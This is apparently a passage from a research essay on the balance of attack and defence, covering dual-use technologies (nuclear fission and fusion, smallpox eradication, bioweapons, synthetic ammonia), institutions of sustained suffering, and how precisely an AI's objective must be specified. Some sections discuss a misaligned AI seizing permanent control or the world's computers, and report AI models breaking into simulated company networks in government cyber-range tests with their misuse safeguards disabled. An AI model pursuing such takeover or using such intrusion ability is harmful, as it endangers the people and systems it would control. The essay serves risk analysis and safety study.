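A more serious objection to Tabarrok is that a balance between attack and defence averaged over centuries does not protect people who lose everything in a single decade. States have often used a temporary advantage to conquer or wipe out other societies, and a later shift back towards defence did not restore the victims. The reply applies this to a misaligned AI, which would need an advantage over humans only long enough to take permanent control. The AI might also not need to defend itself against its own weapons, because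 it could exploit weaknesses that only living things have.

Tabarrok's explanation also doesn't apply to someone who wants to destroy the world and doesn't plan to survive, as Wei Dai points out in a comment on the post. Such people are rare, but they may be hard to deter. In another comment, gwern argues that history can't show how destructive a weapon would be if no government has had a reason to build it. Tabarrok's evidence is therefore more useful for predicting ordinary wars and crime than for estimating the worst harm a new technology would make possible.

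The reply also observes that the deadliest conflicts have killed a growing share of the world's population since 1600. A reader of the reply offers a different explanation for this trend. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's people but barely affected the global figure, whereas the world wars involved much of the world at once. Perhaps more countries now fight at the same time, but wars have not become more destructive for the countries that fight them. This would not make extinction less worrying, since killing everyone would require disaster in every country at once.

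### When attackers have the advantage

Fearon's draft *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) argues that the historical record on military technology suggests the reverse of the conventional view that an advantage for attackers is bad. The conventional reasoning is that such an advantage makes war more tempting and gives peaceful states reason to fear their neighbours. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, part of Fearon's reasoning is that an advantage for attackers makes the results of war more variable, so cautious leaders may avoid starting one.

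Bressler and colleagues find a U-shaped relationship between welfare and the balance of attack and defence. In their model, two states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence has a large advantage, less well off when attack does, and worst off when neither has much of an advantage.

When defence is strong, a small army is enough to keep the peace. Each of the two states in the model has resources worth 1 per period, spends part of them on arms, and in peacetime receives half the value of the disputed issues. If those issues are worth 0.2 and each state spends 0.05 on arms, each is left with 1 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 1.05 per period. As attack becomes easier, states need larger armies to deter each other. If each has to spend 0.5 on arms, it is left with only 0.6 per period, even in peacetime.

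Once attack is easy enough that war breaks out, making it easier still can reduce the damage, for two reasons. First, states spend less on arms as attack gains a clear advantage, because extra arms make the most difference to who wins when attackers and defenders are evenly matched. Second, wars tend to be shorter and more decisive, and a winner that has eliminated its rival can stop paying for protection against it.

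Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none of them could conquer and hold much land. New military organisation and technology let three leaders unify the country by about 1600, and more than two centuries of peace followed. They add that voluntary union would be better than conquest and that leaders have often overestimated how easy conquest would be. Their figures also measure the welfare of states, so they can leave out much of what happens to people. Still, in their model, easier attack does not necessarily lead to a worse outcome, even in war.

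### AI on both sides

Recent tests show how quickly AI has made some attacks easier. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK government, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for them to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

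The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had stronger security and no such path. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

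Nobody was defending the network during these runs. A human security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it, and the AI Security Institute has said its ranges have no penalties for setting off alerts. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The results therefore show that the models can find and follow a route through a well-built network, but not how often they would succeed against active defenders.

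Tests on real software and hardware show a similar improvement but also clearer limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Comparing the five months it took to build the network with the 15 hours it took to break in doesn't show that destruction is easier than creation, because a defender can run the same model on its own network for the same $168 and learn about the same weaknesses. A fairer comparison would set the cost of finding and using a route in against the cost of finding and closing it. Zero Energy measured only the attacker's cost. To say which way AI has shifted the balance, we would also need to know how many flaws defenders fix with AI's help, and how long the fixes take to reach the computers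 that need them.

AI can do some of the defender's work. In a 2016 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found, exploited and patched software flaws without human help. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, argues that publicly downloadable models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention.

Patching may nevertheless be where defenders fall behind. finm, a commenter on Tabarrok's post, suggests that faster technology favours attackers if some part of the defence still moves at human speed. Suppose a hospital needs seven days to test and install a patch. If attackers take 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, the patch arrives in time. If AI cuts that to one day, the hospital is exposed for six days, even if AI wrote the patch in minutes. In the model with 100 flaws, better search tools then keep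 helping the attacker because too few patches arrive in time.

### Separating useful skill from harmful skill

Developers could favour defence by building AI that is good at ordinary programming but poor at hacking. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

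The effect of filtering was real but small compared with the company's progress since its previous model, Kimi K3. That model scored 33.3% on the test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The unfiltered version of the new model scored 57.2 percentage points higher, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Scores near 100% can hide differences in ability, and the filtered version failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one (19% instead of 9.5%), but it was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

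The released model was also very good at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This shows that a developer can remove some hacking ability and keep a very useful model, but it doesn't show whether the model would have been better at programming without the filtering.

Most of the hacking skill probably survived because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Someone who understands why a program works can often see how to make it fail. The AI Security Institute sees attack skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

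Removing the rest of the skill would both help and hurt defenders, who also need to find flaws to fix them. The gain depends on who would otherwise have used the model. Large companies can use other models for defence, but a small organisation that relies on a free one may lose its best way to check its software. Filtering helps most if it weakens attackers more than defenders, and that difference can't be measured with a single hacking score.

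### What attackers want

Attack and defence are different from harm and benefit. The Normandy landings were an attack on a defended coast, and they helped free France from Nazi occupation. A technology that had made defence much easier in 1944 would have protected the occupiers. Likewise, people who break into a torture prison to free the inmates are attackers, and the guards are defenders.

The theory measures success by what attackers capture or get past defences, such as territory taken, soldiers across a border or missiles on target. In most of its examples, the victim loses something of value. The model by Bressler and colleagues explicitly gives a defeated state a payoff of 0 from then on. Representing a conquered population that suffers for generations would require a negative payoff, which the model doesn't have.

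The balance between attack and defence can still affect active disvalue by determining who gains control. A conqueror might use a captured country to cause suffering or to end it, and an AI that seized the world's computers could use them to create misery, happiness or neither. The balance affects how easily someone can seize control, but whether they then cause suffering on a large scale depends on their goals and on the resources this would require.

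## Historical cases of harm and benefit from the same technology

People have used nuclear physics, microbiology and industrial chemistry both to kill people and to keep them alive. Both uses rely on the same science, and sometimes the same factories, so comparing them is a fairer test than comparing unrelated harms and benefits. If harm is easier to engineer, harmful uses should tend to come sooner, cost less or need fewer people for an effect of the same size.

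### Bombs and power stations

At the end of 1938, two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, in which heavy atoms split and release energy. The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, officials held that test because they weren't certain the design would work. Fission first supplied an electricity grid in June 1954, when a small Soviet power station opened at Obninsk.

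The bomb came nine years before nuclear electricity partly because governments wanted it more. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people worked on the American bomb during the war. The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1% of US spending on the war, or about $20 billion in 1996 prices according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. No government put comparable resources into nuclear electricity in the 1940s.

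The designers were a tiny part of this workforce. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, had a couple of thousand staff at most. The great majority of workers built and ran the plants that made the weapon's nuclear material.

Controlled fission came before the bomb. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor, at a power of half a watt. Larger reactors then made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. No reactor could usefully supply a grid until 1954.

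| | Sudden release | Controlled release |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | First atomic bomb test, July 1945 | First reactor, December 1942; first supply to a grid, June 1954 |
| Fusion | First full hydrogen bomb test, November 1952 | First experiment to yield more energy than its lasers delivered, December 2022; no supply to a grid by December 2026 |

The gap between weapon and peaceful use is much longer for fusion, in which light atoms join together. President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and less than three years later the United States tested one nearly 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Researchers have been trying to control fusion ever since.

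In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called the physics of fusion straightforward but said that creating the right conditions in a laboratory was "incredibly difficult". In the 1960s, a Livermore researcher predicted that a laser would need to deliver about 1,000 joules to start fusion. The experiment that succeeded in 2022 used about two million. It released about three million joules, but the lasers drew roughly 300 million from the grid, so it was far from being a source of power.

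Investors are now spending heavily to close that gap. Marshall (2026), in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, puts the money raised since 2021 at $14.2 billion and describes the technology as unproven at commercial scale. In August 2026, Pacific Fusion began building a $1 billion test facility that it hopes will achieve a net energy gain by 2030, according to Heatmap News' *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a $1 Billion Test Reactor* (2026).

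Some of the basic science is also recent. Physicists discovered in 1982 that the hot gas, or plasma, in a fusion reactor suddenly holds its heat better once it receives enough power. A team in Lausanne didn't find a reliable way to predict how much power that takes until 2026, as Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*.

### Why a sudden release is easier

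Fusion fuel has to be hot and dense, and stay that way for long enough. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Hsu, 2025) plots a common measure of progress by date: the product of the fuel's temperature, its density and the time for which it keeps its heat. A hydrogen bomb gets its heat and pressure from an atomic bomb, and it doesn't matter that the device destroys itself. A power station has to create extreme conditions without wrecking its own walls, turn the energy into electricity, and keep doing so for decades.

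The difficulty in using fission for power is keeping the reaction steady. Each atom that splits releases particles called neutrons, which can split more atoms. Power stays constant only if each split leads, on average, to exactly one more. If the average is 1.01, the reaction is about 21,000 times as strong after 1,000 rounds, and if it is 0.99, the reaction has almost died out. An explosion needs an average well above 1, but a much wider range of values will produce one.

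Reactors are easier to control than these numbers suggest. A small share of the neutrons are released seconds after fission, which gives operators time to adjust, and in most designs the reaction weakens as the fuel heats up. Fermi's team could therefore control fission within four years of its discovery. Fusion researchers had no similar advantage.

A brief, uncontained release of energy is easier to engineer than a steady, controlled supply. Such releases usually do harm, but in 1966 Soviet engineers used an underground nuclear explosion to seal a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for nearly three years. A steady supply of electricity can run a torture prison as well as a hospital, so the relative ease of sudden releases helps people who want to destroy something, but not people who want to make suffering last.

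### What nuclear technology has done so far

About 110,000 people died in the initial blasts at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to a US Department of Energy figure in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, and many more died of burns and radiation over the following months. Nuclear power has probably saved more people than the bombs killed. Kharecha and Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) estimates that it prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal.

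These totals leave out the harm that nuclear weapons could still do. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The 1.84 million lives credited to nuclear power over 39 years come to about 47,000 a year. Even if the chance of such a war were only about 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected deaths would cancel that benefit.

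Many people would put the chance far higher. Some would also credit nuclear weapons with deterring other large wars, a benefit that is very hard to measure. Either way, nobody has found a use of nuclear energy that could save five billion people in a year or two. So although the benefit has exceeded the harm so far, the largest harm now possible is far greater than the largest benefit.

### Ending a disease and spreading one

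The campaign against smallpox shows that a very large benefit can be cheap. A vaccine had existed since the 1790s, but smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, explains that the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in 1959 to eradicate the disease but gave the work little money or staff. They approved a properly funded programme in 1966, although its first budget barely passed.

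The new programme began on 1 January 1967, when smallpox was established in 31 countries and territories. The last natural outbreak occurred in Somalia in October 1977. WHO's smallpox staff grew from 50 to just over 100 and worked with tens of thousands of national health workers. They gave about half a billion vaccinations, according to a WHO statement in Channels TV's *How We Eradicated Smallpox* (2020). The whole effort, including the checks afterwards, cost about $300 million over 13 years. The United States, the largest donor, saves the equivalent of its contribution every 26 days because it no longer needs to protect itself against the disease.

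If smallpox had kept killing 1.5 million people a year, it would have killed about 73 million more by late 2026, which puts the campaign's cost at about $4 per death prevented. This overstates the number of deaths prevented, because countries would have continued vaccinating and might have eliminated much of the disease anyway. Even if the campaign had prevented only one year's deaths, it would have cost about $200 per death prevented.

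The atomic bomb cost about $18,000 for each person killed in the initial blasts. Adjusting for inflation between the 1940s and the 1970s would widen the gap between this figure and the smallpox campaign's. The comparison is imperfect because the bomb's makers wanted to win a war, not to kill as many people as possible per dollar. Later bombs also cost far less than the first two because the plants and designs already existed, and the smallpox campaign started with an existing vaccine. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that large harms are always cheaper than large benefits.

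Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication because it had no animal host, survivors were immune for life, its rash made cases easy to spot, and the vaccine could withstand heat. *Lessons and Benefits* calls this combination unique among human infections. An earlier campaign to eradicate malaria failed.

Vaccination has nevertheless worked against many diseases that have not been eradicated. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* used mathematical models to estimate that vaccines against 14 other infections have prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, including 101 million among infants, and account for 40% of the fall in infant mortality worldwide over that period. Preventing these deaths has required vaccinating each new generation, whereas the smallpox campaign could end.

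Persson and Savulescu argue that someone could spread smallpox much faster than WHO eradicated it. The record of attempts to use disease as a weapon is less clear. The Soviet biological weapons programme began around 1928, expanded greatly in the 1970s and continued until President Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992 (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*). The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it had 25,000 to 32,000 employees at its peak, plus about 10,000 more in defence ministry laboratories. The programme's best-documented victims were Soviet citizens, more than 60 of whom died after an accidental release in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

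That death toll is a poor measure of the harm the programme could have done, because the Soviet government built up large stocks that it is not known to have used in a major attack. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds few recorded cases of anyone deliberately using biological weapons since a treaty banned them in the 1970s. Japan had used disease as a weapon in China during the Second World War, and some estimates put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands.

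The programmes' performance by their own standards is better evidence of how easy harm is to engineer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, reviewed by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, examines five of them. She found that they were slow and expensive, and that they seldom achieved what their spending might have suggested. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and much of the necessary skill passes only between people who work together for years. Secrecy, rigid planning and political interference made these problems worse.

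The smallpox campaign also relied on experienced staff, but they could move openly from one country to the next and publish what they learned. People who want to do good on a large scale can usually ask for help in public, an advantage missing from arguments about fragile systems.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and educated members, and it intended to kill. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, puts its worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and cites one leader's estimate that it was worth about $1.5 billion. It recruited scientists and engineers, and it built a plant intended to produce chemical weapons in nearly battlefield quantities. An accident had already closed the plant when the cult carried out its best-known attack, releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

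That attack killed 13 people, and an earlier one in Matsumoto killed eight, according to the later counts in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. Thousands of others reported injuries. The cult also attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. None caused any reported injuries, although Olson notes that doctors might have missed some cases or blamed them on something else. In one attempt, the member responsible for preparing the equipment decided to leave out the toxin.

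The leader of the Aum cult preached about a war that would destroy Japan. The cult's two gas attacks killed 21 people, while a driver with a lorry killed 86 in Nice in 2016. The driver needed little more than a vehicle, but Aum's plan required specialist skills that its money hadn't bought, and every important member had to go through with it.

One group's failure is weak evidence that another would fail. Lynn Eden, introducing the reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, asks whether its conclusions will still hold with new gene-editing methods. If a technology replaced the skills that scientists now learn from one another, Aum's failures would be a poor guide to what a similar group could do.

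### Fertiliser and explosives

Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but plants can't use it in that form because its atoms are tightly bound in pairs. The chemist Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to combine nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, and the German company BASF opened a factory using the process in 1913. Ammonia is a starting point for both fertiliser and explosives. When the First World War cut Germany off from natural nitrate in Chile, synthetic ammonia helped keep its army supplied with explosives.

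Synthesising ammonia was the difficult part of making both fertiliser and explosives. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimates that fertiliser made from synthetic ammonia feeds nearly half of humanity. It also links explosives made from synthetic ammonia to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars.

Neither number measures how many deaths the invention prevented or caused compared with a world without it. Armies would have found some other explosives, and hunger and disease caused many of the deaths in those wars. Without synthetic fertiliser, farmers would have ploughed more land and spread more manure, and fewer people would have been born. But the benefit extends to billions of people, so it probably remains greater after any reasonable adjustment.

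Accidents, unlike planned uses, tend to be harmful. In 1921 a store of fertiliser exploded at BASF's works in Oppau and killed more than 500 people. Fertiliser occasionally explodes by accident, but people almost always have to spread it deliberately for it to help crops. Farmers do this every year because they can sell the harvest.

### How bombed cities recovered

Bombing destroys cities quickly, but they can recover surprisingly fast. Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) found that the typical bombed city returned to its previous size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their earlier paths of population growth by about 1975.

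Studies of other countries found something similar, except in East Germany. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004), in *The strategic bombing of German cities during World War II and its impact on city growth*, found that the effect on West German cities was temporary, but East German cities did not return to their earlier pattern. They think the different economic systems after the war probably explain this. Miguel and Roland (2011) found in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* that heavily bombed Vietnamese districts were no poorer or less densely populated by 2002 than comparable districts.

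A city's population and economy can recover as people move in and have children, but this does not undo the loss to the victims. Recovery also depends on outside help. Hiroshima could draw on the people, railways and food of the rest of Japan, and Japan could trade with countries that the war had barely touched. A war that destroyed every large city at once would remove that help.

### Slavery, camps and factory farms

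Bombs and epidemics mostly destroy things of value. The closest historical cases to producing something bad in itself, and sustaining it, are institutions that have kept people or animals in severe suffering for years, and these took continual work to maintain.

| | What kept it going | What its owners wanted | Place of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slavery | Ships, credit, laws, armed patrols | Profit from forced labour | A means of control and a by-product |
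| Soviet labour camps | Guards, transport, food, state money | Labour and political control | A punishment and a by-product |
| Factory farming | Feed, buildings, breeding, medicine | Cheap meat, eggs and milk | A by-product |

Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and about 10.7 million survived the crossing, according to the SlaveVoyages database. The trade needed ports, insurers and investors, and the plantations needed overseers and laws for capturing people who escaped. Profits from the enslaved people's labour paid for all this, so the system could last for centuries.

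Ending slavery was hard because people who profited from it fought to keep it. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost nearly 2% of its national income every year for sixty years.

The Soviet camps ended much faster once the government changed its policy, because the state supplied their guards and food and could stop doing so. The camps held about 2.5 million prisoners at the start of 1953. Stalin died that March, and within months an amnesty had released about 1.2 million of them.

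Nazi Germany's killing centres show that murder can require much less upkeep than imprisonment. At Treblinka, a few dozen German staff and roughly a hundred guards killed more than 700,000 people, almost all of them Jews, in a little over a year. The camp relied on police and railways across occupied Europe to bring the victims, but very few were kept alive for long.

Factory farming is the largest of these cases by number. By 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Most are chickens, and a chicken bred for meat typically lives about six weeks. Farmers have to feed the animals, heat or cool the buildings and prevent disease, and they have a strong incentive to do so because an animal that dies early earns them nothing.

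Whether this counts as active disvalue depends on what the animals feel and how bad their lives are. A hen in a small cage, or a chicken that has grown too heavy to walk without pain, may well have a life worse than not existing, while a cow that lives mostly on pasture may not. If even a tenth of the 70 billion farmed animals have lives that bad, that is seven billion every year, close to the number of people alive today.

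Farmed animals suffer because extra space and slower-growing breeds make meat more expensive, so a business that ignores the animals' welfare can charge less than one that doesn't. Farmers and customers want almost none of this suffering. Sustaining it takes a great deal of organisation, which customers already pay for in order to get food.

Technologies that greatly benefit people have also made factory farming possible. Synthetic fertiliser helps farmers grow enough feed for billions of animals, and vaccines let them keep large flocks in crowded buildings. Counting only the people a technology kills and saves can therefore miss much of its effect on active disvalue.

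### Which cases people remember

The answer can depend on which examples one starts with. Someone who thinks harm comes first would naturally choose the atomic bomb. Anaesthesia, by contrast, has spared hundreds of millions of people from agony during surgery and has no harmful use on a remotely similar scale.

The records are also incomplete. Suppose people make 100 serious plots to kill on a large scale, and five succeed. If the public learns of all five successes but only five of the 95 failures, the success rate among known plots is 50%, when the true rate is 5%. Aum's failed biological attacks became known largely because police investigated the cult after its gas attack succeeded.

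Benefits can be even harder to see. *Lessons and Benefits* points out that patients thank the people who treat them, whereas successful prevention appears only in statistics, as illnesses that didn't happen. Failed attempts to do good are also forgotten, which makes benefit look easier to achieve than it was. Far more people have heard of the successful smallpox campaign than of the underfunded effort that preceded it.

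The historical record could never include a weapon or accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it. Survivors would find a history without extinction whether the danger had been small or large, so that history can't provide much reassurance about the most extreme harms.

### Why people live longer if destruction is easy

Global life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023, despite two world wars, several enormous famines and the invention of nuclear weapons. This increase doesn't rule out that destruction is very easy.

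Life expectancy rose by an average of about a third of a year per calendar year over that period. If that rate continued, but every 20 years a disaster permanently cut life expectancy by three years, each disaster would undo nine years of progress at once. Life expectancy would still rise by about 18 years over a century, because the small yearly gains would add up to about 33 years and the disasters would remove 15.

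By the same calculation, the trend could reverse if disasters became more frequent, or if a single one were too large to recover from. A nuclear war that ended civilisation would outweigh a century of vaccination, however many lives the vaccines had saved.

Life expectancy also leaves out the misery of prisoners who survive and everything that happens to animals. In many countries, it rose fastest during the decades when factory farming spread around the world. The historical cases therefore give two different reasons for concern. First, a sudden catastrophe could destroy more value than any equally quick action could create, even though the cheapest large benefits have cost much less than the bomb. Second, active disvalue, such as suffering, has needed more upkeep, but it has lasted longest and grown largest where it came with something people were willing to pay for.

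## How precise a goal must be to produce good or terrible outcomes

Factory farming causes suffering on a huge scale because its goal is cheap food, and protecting the animals' welfare costs money. An AI system's objective can also leave out something important. If the system were powerful enough, even a small omission might make the future worthless. It is less clear whether an omission could make the future worse than worthless, because that takes more than the absence of good things.

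### Why human value might be fragile

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human value is both complex and fragile. By "complex" he means that it has high algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. A short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses has to be about as long as the list itself. Yudkowsky explains in *Complexity of value* that an AI that had to do the right thing without learning anything more from humans would need a large amount of data in its objective.

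Fragility is the claim that an objective could include nearly everything humans value and still produce almost nothing of value. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that shares almost every human value but doesn't mind boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. Another mind enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but doesn't care whether it has really done either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission would be this serious, but not that every omission would be.

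LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a shorter entry with the same title, compares this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. But that is because phone numbers that differ by one digit belong to unrelated people. A photograph with a tenth of its dots missing is still recognisable. Which comparison fits value better depends partly on one's moral view, since someone who thinks only pleasure matters might consider the endlessly repeated experience close to ideal.

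How precise a goal must be also depends on how much power people have to pursue what they value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) contrasts the view that pleasure makes a life go well with the view that satisfied preferences do. At present, people who hold either view would favor much the same improvements, such as better health. With technology that could redesign minds, those who value pleasure might favor a state of uniform bliss in which a person has hardly any preferences left to satisfy. A disagreement that hardly affects today's decisions could then determine most of the future's value.

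Language models learn a great deal about what people value from their training text, so programmers don't have to write it all down. This makes the complexity of human values less of an obstacle. However, a system that can describe those values accurately may still pursue something else.

Yudkowsky mostly describes losses of value. He expects a future without human values to be dull, and his usual example is a universe filled with paperclips. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* also describes the likely result as "a dull, boring loss", not necessarily a world full of deliberate evil. If value is as fragile as he thinks, good futures are hard to specify, but it doesn't follow that terrible ones are easy to specify.

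### A future's value as a product

Forethought's earlier paper *No Easy Eutopia* models a similar idea mathematically, with a future's value as the product of many factors between 0 and 1. One factor might be how many lives the future contains, and another how good those lives are. With ten factors of 0.8 each, the future has 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its potential value.

| Ten factors | Their product | Their average |
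|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

If ten equal factors are multiplied together, each must be about 0.99 for the product to reach the 90% needed for a near-best future. The last row shows Yudkowsky's case, in which a single component is missing.

Multiplying factors together makes sense when one determines how much another is worth. Doubling the number of people does no good if their lives have no value. But some good things add value separately. If one planet has a thriving city and another has a forest, losing the forest doesn't make the city worthless. The more a future's value comes from separate parts, the less fragile it is.

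A low product doesn't necessarily mean a bleak future. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, even our world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

A more basic objection is that multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result, so the model cannot represent outcomes that are worse than nothing. A future full of tortured minds would score at least 0, which is no worse than an empty universe.

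One fix is to let some factors be negative. If the number of lives is 0.8, their length is 0.8 and their quality is −0.5, the product is −0.32, so adding more lives correctly lowers the future's value. But if a second factor is also −0.5, the product becomes positive, which wrongly implies that one moral disaster can cancel another.

Adding up the good and the bad separately avoids this problem. A future whose good things are worth 0.11 and whose bad things are worth −0.30 has a total value of −0.19. The amount of bad can also be a product of several factors, such as how many beings suffer, how intensely and for how long. If there were ten such factors and a future scored 0.8 on each, it would contain only about 11% of the worst possible disvalue. The very worst futures would then be hard to reach for the same reason as the very best, because they too would need high scores on every factor.

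### What an arbitrary goal would produce

If developers had no control over an AI's objective, it might end up with almost any goal. The result would probably be neither very good nor very bad, according to a symmetry argument. Every objective U has an opposite, −U, which ranks all outcomes in reverse order. Suppose U is total welfare (happiness minus suffering). An AI pursuing U would fill the universe with happiness, and one pursuing −U would fill it with suffering. If the two objectives are equally likely, so are the two results.

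Most possible objectives don't mention minds. Suppose one in a million concerns welfare, and that half of these produce results worth +100 and half produce results worth −100. The rest produce things like paperclips or a particular pattern of stones, which are worth about 0. The average result and the typical result are then both about 0. People would still lose everything, since an AI pursuing a typical objective would probably use up what they need to live.

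Opposite objectives don't always have opposite effects on people. An AI that maximised the number of paperclips might kill everyone to use their atoms, and one that minimised it might kill everyone because people make paperclips. If the first AI also caused suffering while it worked, we would have no reason to expect the second to cause an equal amount of happiness to offset it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when a capable AI pursues the wrong objective. Each outcome has a true value between −1 and 1, based on the designer's preferences. The paper focuses on cases where most outcomes are close to 0, a few are very good or very bad, and the current world is well above 0.

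Marklund and colleagues distinguish between acting at random and pursuing a random objective. A humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. A superintelligent robot with a random objective will do everything it can to achieve that objective, and will probably leave the world with a value near 0. They call this a catastrophe because the world has lost so much of its value. They add that an AI maximising the exact opposite of the designer's preferences would typically produce a far worse outcome.

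The model can't be used to settle whether an indifferent AI would cause actively bad outcomes, because it assumes that the best objective someone could choose without any information has an average result of at least zero. Zero is also only a point on the designer's scale and need not represent a lifeless world.

What Marklund and colleagues do prove is a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

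bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. *D* measures how far a safe result is from what an arbitrary objective would achieve. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective must also identify good alternatives.

Suppose a safe result has a value of at least 0.5, and the value for an arbitrary objective is 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or about half a megabyte. That is far less than the text used to train a language model, though only some of that text is about what people want. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement could be far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective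 might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. This makes the designer's task much harder than it usually is, since someone who learns that people hate being burned can guess that they also hate being scalded. A second version of the theorem allows perfect inference within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous, because if one outcome in a group is impossible to achieve, similar ones may be impossible too.

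An objective that exactly reverses the designer's preferences contains as much information as one that matches them, because changing the sign turns one into the other. An arbitrary process is therefore very unlikely to produce the reversed objective, but a mistake in a nearly correct design might.

### How the choice of goals affects the result

Even when objectives are chosen at random, an objective U and its reverse, −U, are equally likely only under some methods of choosing. One theoretical method favours objectives that a short program can describe, halving the probability for each extra bit. If describing U takes 20 bits in some programming language and describing −U takes 21, U is twice as likely. The result depends on the language, since −U might have the shorter description in another.

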